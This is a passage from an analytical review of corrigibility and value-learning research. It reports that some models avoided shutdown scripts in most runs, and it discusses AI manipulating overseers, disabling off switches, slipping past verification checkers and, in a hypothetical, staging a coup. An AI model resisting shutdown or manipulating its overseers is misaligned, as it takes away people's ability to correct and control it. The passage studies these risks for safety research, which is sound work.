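Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, give up a different demand, that the AI not cause its shutdown button to be pressed. They propose an AI whose goal is to be shut down, so that if it escapes human control it will press its own button rather than do harm. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious, but their proposal still depends on limiting manipulation.

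Thornley considers training an agent to dislike manipulating the button. The developers would penalise it for actions such as blocking the button, making threats or creating a decoy button. But he thinks there is "no simple formula" for which actions count as manipulation, and the agent might learn to avoid only the specific actions it was penalised for. These problems explain why several researchers have tried to define manipulation, or to find something easier to define that would serve the same purpose. They don't show that "manipulation" is ill-posed, because a concept can be complicated and still have a settled standard.

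### Attempts to define control and manipulation

One can define "blocking" exactly by using a very simple model. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) pairs every act with a variable that is 1 for shutdown and 0 for no shutdown. Blocking means setting the variable to 0 after an instruction to shut down, and a safe agent never does so. This definition covers an agent that disables its switch, but not one that talks its overseer out of giving the instruction.

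Carey and Everitt go further by modeling an AI that can influence what the human asks for. They call an AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions.

- Obedience: if the human asks it to shut down, it does so, together with any agents it has created.
- Vigilance: the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to be better off with one.
- Caution: the human can expect at least a neutral result from shutting it down at any time.

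Carey and Everitt prove that an AI meeting all three conditions has an expected effect on the human that is neutral or better. The vigilance condition rules out lies and threats that stop the human from asking for a shutdown they need. Without the caution condition, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Other manipulation remains possible, as Carey and Everitt acknowledge. An AI might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the harm, a vigilant human has no reason to ask for a shutdown. The AI might even manipulate someone into being vigilant. The original demand was that the AI should not *attempt* to manipulate anyone, but the definition covers only its behaviour and the effects of that behaviour. Carey and Everitt do not formalise intent.

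Carey and Everitt define "control" more successfully. Alexander Turner had suggested testing control by asking what would happen if people changed their minds. An AI is "non-obstructive" if, had the human held different values and acted on them, letting the AI run would still have been at least as good by those values as shutting it down. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI passes this test for every change that leaves the human vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. One of their examples is a chatbot that manipulates a user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. The user gets a good result, but the definition correctly classifies the user as not in control, because the chatbot would have failed if the user's only wish had been for it to obey.

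So Carey and Everitt have defined control rather than just renamed it, but vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. A developer who could write that function down could tell the AI to maximise it, and would need a shutdown button much less. Carey and Everitt accept that an algorithm that needs the function as an input would not be a satisfactory solution. As in the off-switch game, the definition is exact only if the human's utility function is exact.

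In 2017, Christiano proposed a broader notion of corrigibility, based on an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. Most overseers would prefer to understand what the AI is doing and to be able to correct it, so an AI that got their preferences right would inform them and accept correction. On this view, manipulation is roughly influence that the overseer would not want. But an overseer whom the AI has successfully manipulated may be content, so the definition has to refer to what they would have wanted without the manipulation, which makes it circular.

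Christiano, however, does not think an exact definition is necessary. He argues that an AI which is corrigible enough will help people make it more so. Developers would then only have to get close, in the way that a ball released anywhere in a basin rolls to the bottom. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), no existing result settles whether training leads into such a basin or towards an AI that protects its goals. If Christiano's argument were right, the missing definition would matter much less. But it assumes that overseers can recognise when the AI needs correcting. An AI that was nearly corrigible but reassured people too much might never prompt them to fix that habit.

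Max Harms agrees that there is a basin around corrigibility, but not that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences will lead into it. In *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), he proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal, so that it aims to empower a particular person or group to correct its flaws and direct what it does. This removes the conflict with the normal goal, because the AI has no separate goal to protect. According to a podcast interview with Harms, earlier approaches treated corrigibility as a constraint on goals such as making the world good, and those goals gave the AI reasons to resist correction. According to the same interview, essentially nobody has tested Harms's proposal, even with benchmarks or training runs.

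The definition matters more in this proposal because the AI no longer has any other goal. "Empower" has clear cases, such as giving the overseer a working off switch. But suppose the AI can either explain a problem fully, which would take the overseer a month to follow, or give a short summary that leads to the right decision. People may disagree about which leaves the overseer with more power. They may also disagree about whether the summary is manipulative, since the AI has to choose what to leave out. Harms has replaced a list of things to avoid with a single positive aim, but the borderline cases are much the same.

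### Nayebi's ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to avoid both vague terms and the human's full utility function. His agent has five separate goals, in order of importance:

1. Wait for the human's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

Each goal has a score and a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval. For example, suppose task scores lie between −1 and 1 and the weights are 10, 6, 5, 3 and 1. An agent that waits for approval gets at least 10 − 5 − 3 − 1 = 1, even if it lies, has a large impact and fails at the task. An agent that acts without approval gets −10 for that, and its total is at most −10 + 5 + 1 = −4.

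Nayebi proves that the best policy for a single round always waits, tells the truth and chooses the option with the least impact. This settles the conflict between obedience and the normal goal by ranking them. The proof assumes that waiting never affects the off switch, so it does not cover an agent that waits, gets approval, and then takes an action that disables the switch.

Truthfulness replaces non-manipulation here. A message is true if it matches the state of the world and the agent's observations, and this definition is exact once someone has fixed the language. Nayebi acknowledges in the proof that a truthful message can still leave out crucial information. He relies on the fourth goal to prevent irreversible actions that the human has not explicitly approved, but the human might approve one because of what the agent left out.

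The last step of the proof makes this more worrying. When several true messages have equally low impact, the best policy sends the one that leads to the highest expected task score, given how the human will respond. If the task score wrongly favours a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, the agent could tell the owner, truthfully, that the plan is cheap and that the camera will show a diamond afterwards. Most people would call it manipulation to choose words this way to get approval for a bad plan, so Nayebi's definition, although exact, doesn't capture manipulation.

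For longer tasks, Nayebi represents loss of human control as a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Each action moves the meter by an amount the designer chooses in advance, and the agent must not raise the meter's expected level more than doing nothing would. The reading therefore depends on the designer's earlier judgement of how much each action affects control. If the designer set the amount for persuasive but misleading summaries to zero, the meter would show no loss of control from them, however often the agent used them.

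The guarantee over many steps is also weak. Nayebi allows for errors in learning the goals and in planning, and shows that the chance of a violation is at most proportional to those errors. But the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the agent counts each step half as much as the one before, ten steps multiply the bound by 1,023. Even small errors can then push the bound above 1, where it guarantees nothing.

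### Checking a modified agent

Nayebi's design assumes that every copy of the agent inherits the five goals. An attacker might overwrite them, and the overseers would then want to know whether the modified agent was still corrigible. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof works like the one for Rice's theorem, using an agent that disables its off switch if some other program ever halts. This result, too, covers arbitrary agents rather than ones designed to be checked, and it assumes an exact definition of a violation.

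Nayebi then considers a limited number of steps and argues that a checker can quickly decide whether the agent is safe over those steps, meaning that the probability of a violation is exactly zero. The checker in the proof simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to protect privacy, and labels the agent safe if the estimated frequency of violations is below one in four. An agent that disabled its switch in 10 percent of runs would nearly always pass. The proof therefore shows only that a fast checker can distinguish agents that never misbehave from those that misbehave often.

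The exact version is still decidable if each step has finitely many possible outcomes, because a slower checker could try every combination of outcomes. But an agent might disable its switch only if its random choices satisfy a large logical formula, so a checker that was always right and fast could also solve satisfiability quickly. For agents in general, limiting the number of steps turns an undecidable problem into one that is probably intractable.

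Overseers can at least test the most precise demand directly. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests at different points in recordings of AI agents working on tasks and evaluates how the models respond. Such a test starts with a request, so it would not reveal an agent that had persuaded its overseer not to make one.

Whether a model allows itself to be shut down depends partly on how the instructions are worded. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the instructions told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent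 when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem.

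## Value learning: whether there are true values to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is unsure of the human's utility function, and Carey and Everitt's definition of control refers to the same function. To learn someone's values, an AI would have to find that function or a substitute for it. If people have such a function, the obstacles to learning it are missing evidence and slow computation, but if not, somebody has to decide what an AI should learn instead.

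### The easy goal inference problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano sets aside practical obstacles by giving the solver unlimited computation and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable description of roughly what that person wants, which need not be a utility function. Christiano still considers the problem wide open, and thinks it would be very tough even if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

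The table predicts the person's behavior perfectly, but that is not enough to identify her values. Suppose a smoker buys cigarettes every morning and says every evening that she wants to quit. She may want to quit and keep lapsing, or she may enjoy smoking and say otherwise to please her family. The table fits both accounts. An AI that did her shopping would need to know which one was right, because imitating her would only reproduce both the purchases and the stated wish to quit.

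Christiano argues that the hard part is modelling mistakes. An AI that only has to match an expert needs an accurate model of the expert, but one that has to do better also needs to know where the expert goes wrong, so that it can keep the rest of the expert's behaviour. Work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, usually assumes very simple mistakes, often that people choose at random with a bias towards the better option. If someone eats cake on 70 days out of 100 and salad on the rest, then under this model they prefer cake and slipped 30 times. A dieter might say that they prefer salad and slipped 70 times. Both accounts fit the same behaviour, so predicting it more accurately would not help us choose between them.

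Asking what the human brain is "really" optimising does not help either. Christiano thinks the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what people hope an AI will pursue for them. Simple models of human mistakes work in narrow areas such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. He expects these models to fail for tasks such as designing a city or running a company.

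The easy goal inference problem therefore has no known solution, even with unlimited computation. This may just mean that nobody has thought of the right method, as Poe's mistake about chess showed. Christiano accepts that progress in cognitive science might produce an answer, but he thinks it is much more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined".

### A preference cycle

A full record of someone's choices can leave the question open. For example, suppose Maria picks job A over job B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking of the jobs fits all three choices, but three different rankings each fit two.

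| Ranking, best first | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Fits | Fits | Mistake |
| B, C, A | Mistake | Fits | Fits |
| C, A, B | Fits | Mistake | Fits |

Each of the other three possible rankings contradicts two choices, so an AI that looks for the ranking with the fewest mistakes finds a three-way tie.

More data of the same kind will not break the tie. Suppose the AI assumes that Maria makes a mistake with probability *e* each time she chooses. Under each of the three rankings, the probability of her three answers is *e*(1 − *e*)<sup>2</sup>. If she gives the same answers *n* times, the probability under each ranking is that number to the power *n*. The repetition does show that random mistakes are a poor explanation, since they would not keep happening on the same question, but it doesn't show which of her answers is the mistake.

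We can also assume the AI knows how Maria decides. Suppose she compares any two jobs on pay, interest and hours, and takes the one that is better on at least two of these.

| | Pay | Interest | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| Job B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| Job C | Worst | Middle | Best |

This explains all her choices, but it does not show which job she wants most. Economists often object that someone with such preferences could lose money. Maria would pay a little each time to switch from B to A, from A to C, and from C back to B, the job she started with. This gives her a reason to revise one of the three choices, but not any particular one.

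Other evidence might break the tie, such as Maria's choice from all three jobs at once or her verdict after a week's thought. But if these pointed to different jobs, somebody would have to decide which had more authority. Until then, each ranking is an admissible sharpening of "what Maria wants", and the question of which job she wants most is ill-posed. Other questions about her preferences can still have clear answers. If she would take any of the three jobs over job D, then D is not her favourite on any ranking.

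Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann published a result in 2018 that looks similar but concerns missing evidence. They assumed that a person has a definite goal and showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal it, because a perfectly rational person pursuing a goal acts exactly like a perfectly irrational person with the opposite goal. Their question has a right answer, whereas nobody has said what would make an answer about Maria's favourite job right.

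### Stable preferences and constructed ones

Maria's cycle matters little for value learning if most people's underlying preferences are stable and consistent, as many methods for learning goals assume they are. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models people as planners who plan a few steps, act, and then plan again. Such a person might walk up to a locked door and have to go back for the key. The wasted trip is a mistake, but it is also good evidence that they want something behind the door. A program that allows for such mistakes can recognise a goal even when the attempt to reach it fails.

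In these cases the person has a goal and makes mistakes only about how to achieve it. The smoker's case is different because it is unclear whether buying cigarettes is such a mistake or reflects what she wants.

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a conflict between two ordinary ways of asking people what they prefer. They offered pairs of bets such as these:

- The safe bet gives a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1.
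- The long shot gives a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In one experiment, 127 of 173 people later put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet from a pair. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but reported in 1979 that they had reproduced it.

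These answers form a cycle like Maria's. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $3.80. They prefer the safe bet to the long shot, value the long shot as much as $6, prefer $6 to $3.80, and value $3.80 as much as the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often have no existing preference to report, and instead construct one when asked, in a way that depends partly on the form of the question. People focus more on the amounts of money when they name a price, and more on the chances of winning when they choose.

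A defender of stable preferences can reply that one of the answers is wrong. Slovic himself, with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, found in 1990 that most of these reversals arise because people overprice the long shot, asking more for it than the amount of cash they would choose over it. But calling this overpricing treats the choices as the standard. Most people also demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, but the economist John List found in 2003 that experienced traders of sports cards showed much less of this effect. This suggests that practice can correct some mistakes. However, people get little practice at choosing a career, and none at choosing humanity's long-term future, which is where an AI would most need to know what they want.

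If people construct their preferences when asked, an AI that learns by asking questions also helps produce the answers. An AI that would gain if its owner favored long shots could ask the owner to price bets instead of choosing between them. Developers could forbid this only if they had decided which way of asking was right.

### Incomplete preferences and plural values

Even a thoughtful person may have no preference between some options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, argues that people's values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all. The paper also objects that a list of preferences leaves out the reasons behind them. In its authors' view, developers should align an AI with standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

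Incomplete preferences do not by themselves make value learning ill-posed. If someone has no preference between law and music, a value learner should report that rather than produce a complete ranking, so it would be a mistake to require a utility function as output. The easy goal inference problem does not require one, since any reasonable description of the person's values counts as a solution.

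Maria is harder to describe in this way because she makes the same choices every time. We could remove the cycle by saying that she has no preference among A, B and C, but we would then be dismissing three firm answers to avoid picking one of them as the mistake.

The proposal to use negotiated standards avoids the question of what people's true values are. The people who negotiate create the standard, like the architect and client who settled the requirements of a house as they went along. Once the negotiators agree, an AI can either meet the standard or fail to meet it. Someone still has to decide who takes part in the negotiation.

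*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) centers on this question. The usual definition of alignment, acting according to human intentions or values, does not specify whose. The company that builds a system, the customer who uses it and the people it affects often want different things. One of LaCroix's examples is software that predicts where crimes will happen, and the communities it affects most have the least power to correct it. On this view, institutions have to keep deciding whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

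Combining people's values can fail even if each person's are perfectly clear. The table of jobs also describes three people choosing a policy, if we read "Pay", "Interest" and "Hours" as the names of voters. Each voter has a consistent ranking, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can escape such trouble completely. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can do all of the following:

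- always produce a consistent overall ranking;
- respect preferences that everybody shares;
- compare two options using only how people rank those two;
- prevent any one person from dictating the result.

Each of these demands is exact, so the obstacle is that they conflict. The people involved have to give one up, and they can't determine which through more computation or better knowledge of what each voter wants.

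### Coherent extrapolated volition

One could say that the smoker really wants whatever she would want after thinking about it properly. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses this as a formula, in which the utility of a possible world is how good the author would judge that world to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The author doesn't know the function and doubts that it has a simple description. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. Developers describe a procedure instead of listing values, and tell the AI to treat the result as the target. If the description is exact, the target is exact too, even if nobody can run the procedure, just as a large formula has a definite number of solutions even if nobody can count them.

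The best-known version is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004. In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful assistant should give him box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky extends the idea from one missing fact to everything people do not know or have not thought through, and from Fred to all of humanity. The procedure has roughly four steps.

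1. Build a model of each person.
2. Work out what each would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had grown up more closely with everyone else.
3. Find the wishes on which these improved people agree, and set aside those on which they differ widely.
4. Act on the wishes that remain.

The procedure might settle the smoker's case. If she wishes she were someone who didn't smoke, and would still wish it if she knew all the facts, her cigarette purchases are the mistake. But carrying out the second step in full would require simulating about eight billion people through years of thought, and Yudkowsky expected an AI to estimate the result instead.

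The description also leaves many choices open. The first step does not determine whether "each person" includes infants, people who have died, or people not yet born. In the second step, the order in which people learn things may affect what they conclude. Suppose Maria first hears the argument that her preferences could cost her money, decides to compare C with A on pay alone, and now prefers A. If she had been thinking about her health at the time, she might have revised a different preference. People may wish to be both more loyal and more independent, and the procedure needs a way to weigh these wishes against each other. In the third step, somebody has to decide how much agreement is enough.

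Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to answer such questions by proceeding as people would wish it to. But an AI needs some initial rule to find out what people would wish, and different initial rules may lead to different answers. If every reasonable rule led to the same answer, coherent extrapolated volition would resemble computability, which many different definitions pick out equally well. Otherwise, it would resemble Bertrand's random chord, where the probability depends on how the chord is chosen. Finding out which is the case would require running the procedure from several starting points, and nobody can run it even once, so a computational obstacle prevents us from discovering whether the target is well defined.

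### One person with an unlimited computer

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, used a single person and an exact mathematical description. In outline, the definition works as follows.

1. Make a long and detailed record of what one person's brain receives and how it responds. Take all the programs that would reproduce this record, and give the simpler ones more weight. These programs, taken together, stand for the person.
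2. Imagine the person in a simple virtual environment, with an unlimited computer and as much time as they want to think about what would be good.
3. Treat whatever the person finally enters into the computer as the AI's utility function.

The definition amounts to a program that would output the utility function if somebody ran it for an unimaginably long time, so nobody has to define "good", "mistake" or "reflection". Neither people nor an AI could run it that long, so the AI would have to reason about the likely output, as a mathematician can reason about a number too large to calculate.

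Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He later added that a powerful AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and that a person in such strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from people in the real world.

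The unlimited computer also creates a danger. The imagined person might use it to predict the real AI, to make sure that the utility function is safe to hand over. The AI's behavior would then affect what the person sees. An AI that understood this might behave in whatever way would persuade the person to enter a goal that is easy to achieve.

The definition is exact only once developers have chosen the person, the period to record, the programming language in which to measure simplicity, the instructions the person receives and the furnishings of the virtual room. Each complete set of choices defines one utility function. Recording Maria on a Monday might give a different function from recording her on a Friday, or from recording her neighbour. As with a precise way of drawing a chord, exactness does not show that the definition captures what people meant. Anyone who calls the result someone's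 "true values" still has to explain why these choices were better than others.

### A chain of delegates

In their ELK report, Christiano and colleagues outlined a different procedure that stays closer to real people. It assumes researchers have solved ELK, so an AI gives honest answers to clear questions about the future. "How good will the next thousand years be?" is not a clear question, and people today may lack the concepts to answer it, such as those needed to judge whether some alien form of life matters morally. The procedure replaces this question with a long series of simpler ones.

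1. The vault's owner considers the people to whom she could hand over her decisions, usually versions of herself a day from now. Suppose that if the AI locks the door, tomorrow's owner will have had dinner, and if it doesn't, she will have missed a meal. The owner can find this out by asking, and she picks the version who was fed.
2. That person picks a delegate in the same way. She doesn't exist yet, so the AI predicts what she would say.
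3. The chain continues for a long time. Later delegates have learned more, and gradually form views about questions that the owner cannot judge.
4. The AI takes the action today that it predicts the last delegate would like most.

Each delegate only has to judge what happens over a short period to people much like themselves. But the number of possible futures grows exponentially. If the AI has ten options a day, a 30-day month can go 10<sup>30</sup> ways. Christiano and colleagues hope the AI can work out that people will want safety and resources, though they do not expect it to predict in any detail what distant delegates will think. It could then protect people, gather resources for them and leave the difficult questions until people have answers. An AI seeking power for itself would have to reason about a similar chain of its own future copies, so an honest AI of equal ability should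 be able to do the same for people.

Small mistakes could accumulate along the chain. A century contains about 36,500 daily choices. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending the chain in a bad direction, and later delegates never corrected a mistake, the chain would have about a 97 percent chance of going wrong. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of risk reasonable and essentially inevitable, because people already decide each day what sort of person to be tomorrow. This is a good defence of the chain as a way of making decisions, but it does not show that the last delegate's opinions are what the owner truly values today.

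The chain also needs a rule for cases where something changes a person's values without their noticing. Suppose the owner sees a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer to make her want to devote her life to making paperclips five years later. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to her. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many futures that look equally good to her now, but in which she happens to see different advertisements. In nearly all of them she thinks making paperclips is a poor use of a life, so the AI should distrust the exception.

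Christiano and colleagues then describe a case in which this rule gives the wrong answer. People can breathe many slightly different atmospheres without immediate harm, but nearly all of these slowly drive them mad. Ordinary air is then atypical, so the rule would favour the conclusions of the mad. They would therefore make an exception for the conditions most similar to those in which humans evolved. This is sensible, but we know to add it only because we can already tell sanity from madness. People would have to recognise each further exception in the same way, and they might miss one that involved a change they had never imagined.

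Because the real world involves chance, each delegate also has to choose a probability distribution over successors, and a rule has to combine the opinions of everyone who might result. Christiano and colleagues think this can be done, though not easily. They also want the people who judge a future to be different from the people living in it, because otherwise the AI could get a good rating by making the inhabitants easy to please. But the judges may then have different preferences from anyone in the future they are judging. Delegates might also hide their regrets, because if they admit that an earlier decision was bad, the AI will avoid the future that leads to them and they will never exist.

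Christiano and colleagues use the chain to argue that honest answers to clear questions might be enough to guide a powerful AI. They do not offer it as a fully precise definition, or even necessarily a desirable one.

Work on a definition has not advanced much since. The 2026 personal overview of ARC's research lists "something to align to" among the ingredients of ARC's plan. This has to be a mathematically well-defined function that scores the model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, by how good they are. The overview accepts "even a slow and impractical one" because ARC hopes to estimate how a model behaves without running every case, but the function must still be defined. The overview favours a local approach like the chain of delegates, in which an AI keeps its user safe and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. It also calls this the most neglected part of the agenda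 and expects it to be years before anyone can test it.

### What learning costs once the target is fixed

Suppose that people have settled on an exact target. An AI still has to learn it, and several results describe how much this costs.

Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. In it, a human and a robot work toward the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot learns this by watching the human, who may act partly to teach it. In general, planning for two agents with different information is complete for the complexity class NEXP, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

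This case is easier. Nayebi (2025) notes in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that it reduces to a problem for one agent who cannot see the whole situation. The reduction works because the human knows everything the robot knows and also knows the reward function. We can therefore imagine a coordinator who sees only what the robot sees. The coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a list with one action for each reward function the human might have. The coordinator does not know which action on the list the human will take, but learns from watching what they do.

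The simpler problem can still be intractable, because planning a limited number of steps with incomplete information is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. The lists of instructions add to the work, since 5 possible actions and 20 possible reward functions give 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 95 trillion, different lists. In 2018, Dhruv Malik and colleagues found a method that avoids this exponential growth in the number of lists by using the fact that the human knows the reward function.

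All of this assumes that the human has one of the reward functions on the robot's list. If the list consisted of Maria's three rankings, the robot would start by assigning each a probability of 1/3. Because all three explain her choices equally well, these probabilities would stay the same after it watched her choose a thousand times. The robot would treat this as ordinary uncertainty about a hidden fact and keep looking for evidence that does not exist.

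Nayebi's published theorems measure how much communication people and AI systems need. They concern *N* agents and *M* objectives, each of which gives every possible state of affairs a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different information and different beliefs. They exchange messages until, for each objective, any two of them very probably expect scores within ε of each other. For some objectives and starting beliefs, every method requires at least a constant multiple of

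*M N*<sup>2</sup> log(1/ε)

bits, however fast the agents can compute. Twice as many objectives double this minimum, and twice as many agents multiply it by four. Demanding closer agreement costs much less. Halving ε adds only about one bit for each objective and pair of agents, apart from the constant.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives. The general bound only partly supports this conclusion. If the bound's constant were 1, the minimum for 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and a tolerance of 0.001 would be about 100 million bits, or 12 megabytes, which is less than many videos. The minimum becomes enormous only if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. The theorem does not address whether human values are like that or follow from a manageable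 number of principles.

Another of Nayebi's bounds is more worrying. It covers agents who reach shared starting beliefs by a particular method and change their minds only gradually as messages arrive. The minimum is then a constant multiple of

*M N*<sup>2</sup> (*D*ν + log(1/ε))

where *D* is the number of possible states in the smallest task and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. A task with 100 yes-or-no features has 2<sup>100</sup> states, so unless the agents begin in almost perfect agreement, they could never exchange enough messages. But this applies to one family of methods, and other methods might need far fewer.

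In both theorems, the objectives are exact functions that all the agents already share. The agents disagree only about the state of the world, and so about how well it scores on those functions. The bounds would be the same if the objectives had nothing to do with what anybody wanted.

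## Does a missing definition make a worst-case problem unsolvable?

Nayebi's bounds apply only once people have settled on exact objectives, and nobody has done this for human values. One might conclude that nobody can ever guarantee an AI's alignment with those values. The argument runs as follows:

1. The target, such as "human values" or "no manipulation", has no precise definition.
2. Without a precise definition, there is no fact about whether a method succeeds.
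3. A worst-case guarantee needs such a fact for every case that might arise.
4. So no method can come with a worst-case guarantee.

If this were right, faster computers and more evidence would make no difference.

### Four sceptical papers

Few researchers would dispute the first premise. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats two common complaints, that work on value alignment is vague and that measurements of it are "subjective at best". Four other papers argue that current approaches cannot guarantee the alignment or control of advanced AI. All four mention the missing definition, but they base their conclusions mostly on other obstacles.

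*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) lists "values are vague" as the first reason why alignment is hard, since there is no unique set of values to align with. Its main argument, however, is about conflicting demands. A robot in a nursing home needs autonomy, creativity and the ability to make its own plans, and Minai argues that these same qualities would allow it to deceive and disobey. Minai therefore recommends aiming for "bounded alignment", meaning behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. The conflict is weaker than Minai suggests, because an agent that can deceive people need not tend to do so. "Almost always" is also too weak for the worst-case standard. A system that handles a billion requests a day and behaves acceptably in 999,999 of every million still fails a thousand times a day.

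Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, calls the control problem "ill-defined" but then defines it, combining more than thirty earlier definitions into the question of how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. Yampolskiy concludes that it can't, at least for an AI that keeps improving itself. If people are in charge, they may give harmful orders, and if the AI is in charge, people are not in control. This too is an argument from conflicting demands, and it works only if "safely" means that no order could ever do harm. The worst-case standard is much less demanding, since a method can meet it by never producing an AI that deceives its developers and resists correction. Yampolskiy also accepts that easier versions of the problem have solutions, since anyone can check the source code of a program that only plays noughts and crosses.

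Großmann argues at length that alignment is not well defined. If people call an AI misaligned whenever its actions lead to harm, their judgment depends on when they make it. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. People might have judged it aligned at the time and misaligned decades later, if the technology had done great damage by then. People could instead fix a target in advance, but they disagree about what it should be, and AI may gradually change the values they judge it by. Yet the argument that alignment is unsolvable assumes an exact target for the sake of argument, and relies on theorems about verification, the limits of monitoring and the imperfections of training. Großmann also accepts that narrow, well-specified problems can be solved under restricted conditions.

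*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) comes closest to the argument from vagueness. Spizzirri describes three difficulties with writing down human values once and having an AI optimise for them. Records of what people chose don't show what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so "there are no correct weights" for combining them. And a widely used AI changes the world until the concepts in its instructions no longer fit. The second difficulty is a claim that the standard is missing. But Spizzirri concludes only that a fixed specification is not enough for autonomous systems whose abilities keep growing, and accepts that it is often adequate for limited tools that people monitor. Spizzirri would prefer AI whose values continue to develop through contact with people, but acknowledges that checking whether such a system works as intended would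 be at least as difficult. This proposal therefore offers no worst-case guarantee either.

### Guarantees for vague targets

The second premise is false as it stands, because a vague target still has clear cases. Yampolskiy describes four kinds of control a passenger might have over a self-driving car. When the passenger says "Please stop the car!", the first car stops in the middle of the motorway. The second pulls over at the first safe place, and the third drives on to a rest stop because the passenger probably needs a toilet. The fourth doesn't wait for orders, and stops at a gym because the passenger could use the exercise. People may disagree about which of these passengers is in control, but a passenger whose car ignores the order and drives into a river has none of the four kinds of control.

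The third premise also fails, because a method can succeed in every case even if nobody has settled the definition. Suppose the vault's owner wants a door that always locks before dark. Nobody can say to the minute when dusk turns into darkness, but a door that locks at noon succeeds on every sharpening of "dark". Now suppose the owner wants the door to lock at the moment it gets dark. An engineer could build a lock with a sensor set to any exact level of light, but no single lock is right on every sharpening, so the owner has to choose a level first.

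In general, there are four possibilities.

- One method succeeds on every sharpening. The owner can use it without choosing between them.
- Every sharpening has a successful method, but no method succeeds on all of them. The owner has to choose a sharpening, and can then solve the problem.
- Some sharpenings have a successful method and others have none. Whether the problem is solvable depends on the owner's choice.
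- No sharpening has a successful method. The problem is unsolvable whatever the owner chooses.

The problem is clearly unsolvable only in the last case, where making the term precise would not help. The cause there must be conflicting demands, missing evidence or too little computation, so a missing definition cannot make a problem unsolvable by itself. The argument from vagueness would also undermine its own conclusion, because if there were no facts about which methods succeed, there would be no fact that they all fail.

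This assumes that the term can be made precise in at least one admissible way. If a term refers to nothing, as "phlogiston" does, there is nothing to guarantee, and people need a different target.

Researchers can also limit a guarantee to clear failures. Christiano and colleagues, for example, require only that a model never give an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. Such a guarantee is valuable if the worst outcomes are clear failures. They imagine an AI called Cakey, which developers train by scoring its cakes from 1 to 10. Once it is clever enough, Cakey launches a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. People can recognize this as a failure without a theory of human values.

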